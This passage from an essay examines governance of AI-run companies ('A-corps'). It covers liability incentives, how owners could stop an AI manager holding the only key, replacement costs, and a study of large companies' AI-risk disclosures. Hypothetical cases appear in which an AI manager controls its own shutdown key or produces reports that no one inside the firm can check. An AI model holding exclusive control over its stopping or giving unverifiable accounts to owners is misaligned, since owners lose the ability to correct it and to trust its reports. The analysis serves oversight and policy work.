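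That incentive is weak when the company is poor. Suppose a shortcut would earn an A-corp $10,000 but carries a 5 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000, so nobody should take it. But a company with only $50,000 to lose has an expected loss of $2,500, so it profits from the shortcut. It would need to have more than $200,000 at stake for the expected loss to exceed the gain. A rule requiring capital or insurance could fix this, and Arbel and colleagues are open to making owners liable for more, even without limit.

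It is less clear who could stop an A-corp. Whoever holds the key can cancel the permissions of lesser agents. If the AI manager has the only copy, the owner needs another way to stop it, such as a court order or control of the company's computing. A legislature adopting the proposal should probably require that owners can always cancel the manager's key. It would also have to change existing law, because a Delaware corporation must have human directors.

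### How much control ownership provides

People have long controlled companies they could not run themselves. In some ways an automated company should be easier to control than an ordinary one. An owner can give software a new target without persuading a workforce, and can test a rival system on last year's data before switching. Unlike replacing employees, replacing software requires no severance pay, and there is no risk that it will resign and join a competitor.

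An owner's bargaining power over an automated system depends on the cost of replacing it. Suppose a replacement would cost $300,000, including sales lost while it learns the business, and the owner looks five years ahead. Even if she knows exactly how much worse the old system performs, she will put up with losing as much as $60,000 a year before she switches. If she thinks a replacement has only an even chance of doing better, she will put up with a suspected loss of up to $120,000 a year. The cost of replacement may grow as a system like Steve adapts to a business, because a new system would start without what the old one has learned.

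A shareholder may find it hard to know that anything is wrong. In an ordinary company, a bookkeeper who sees false figures can tell the auditor, and a salesman can tell a director that customers are angry. If software does all the work and writes the reports, nobody inside the company can contradict them. Owners can reduce this risk by getting information from elsewhere, such as bank statements, customer surveys or an auditor who uses a different vendor's AI. A shareholder with 1 percent of a large company has little reason to pay for such checks herself, since she would get only 1 percent of the benefit. That problem is much older than AI, but it makes the board's reports more important.

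Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment even if people start with nearly all of it. His comparison with England's landed aristocrats is partly about growth rates. Suppose an old elite owns 90 percent of a country's wealth and newcomers own the rest. If the elite's wealth grows by 2 percent a year and the newcomers' by 7 percent, then after about 46 years the elite is two and a half times as rich but owns only half of the country's wealth.

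The comparison leaves out that anyone can now buy shares in automated companies. An aristocrat who kept all his money in land missed the growth of the factories, but he could have bought shares in them too. For human owners as a group to fall behind, wealth would have to accumulate in entities that no human owns, such as memberless companies, or governments would have to stop enforcing shareholders' claims. Neither is happening on any large scale. But Millidge's conclusion is more plausible for control than for income, since shareholders can collect dividends even if they can't follow the company's decisions.

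Even if shareholders can control an automated company, that does little for people who own little or no stock. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the stock that households own. Uber's shareholders could change the algorithm that sets drivers' pay, but that gives no say to a driver who owns no shares.

### What the largest companies disclose

Shareholders will find little in public documents about how much their companies have delegated to AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, searched them for terms related to AI, and used a language model to identify passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks. People then reviewed the result for each company and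 risk. The researchers also asked 173 of the companies for corrections, and 16 responded.

One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency, which includes people handing key decisions to AI systems and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk, although 96 of the 100 deploy AI.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
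|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |

The estimate of 0.4 percent comes from those four companies alone, because none of the 100 drawn from the lower ranks acknowledged the risk. The true share could be as high as 3.1 percent. All four are in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. IBM warned that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently. Salesforce mentioned that its AI might send emails that no sales manager had reviewed. Neither statement is about a board losing control of a company.

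These figures probably understate how much companies think about the problem. The bank PNC warned in its annual report that people may sometimes be better than automated tools at noticing anomalous data, but Saeri and colleagues counted this as a concern about reliability. They counted L'Oréal's promise not to rely too much on algorithmic decisions without human oversight as a concern about overreliance. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it in public, or mention it and do nothing. The sample, drawn in December 2025, excludes companies that were not publicly listed then, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

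Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and to say which of their safeguards addresses each one. They cite climate reporting as a precedent. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European competitors. But emissions can all be measured in tons. A board that wanted to report how many important decisions it had left to software would first have to define "important" and "left to software."
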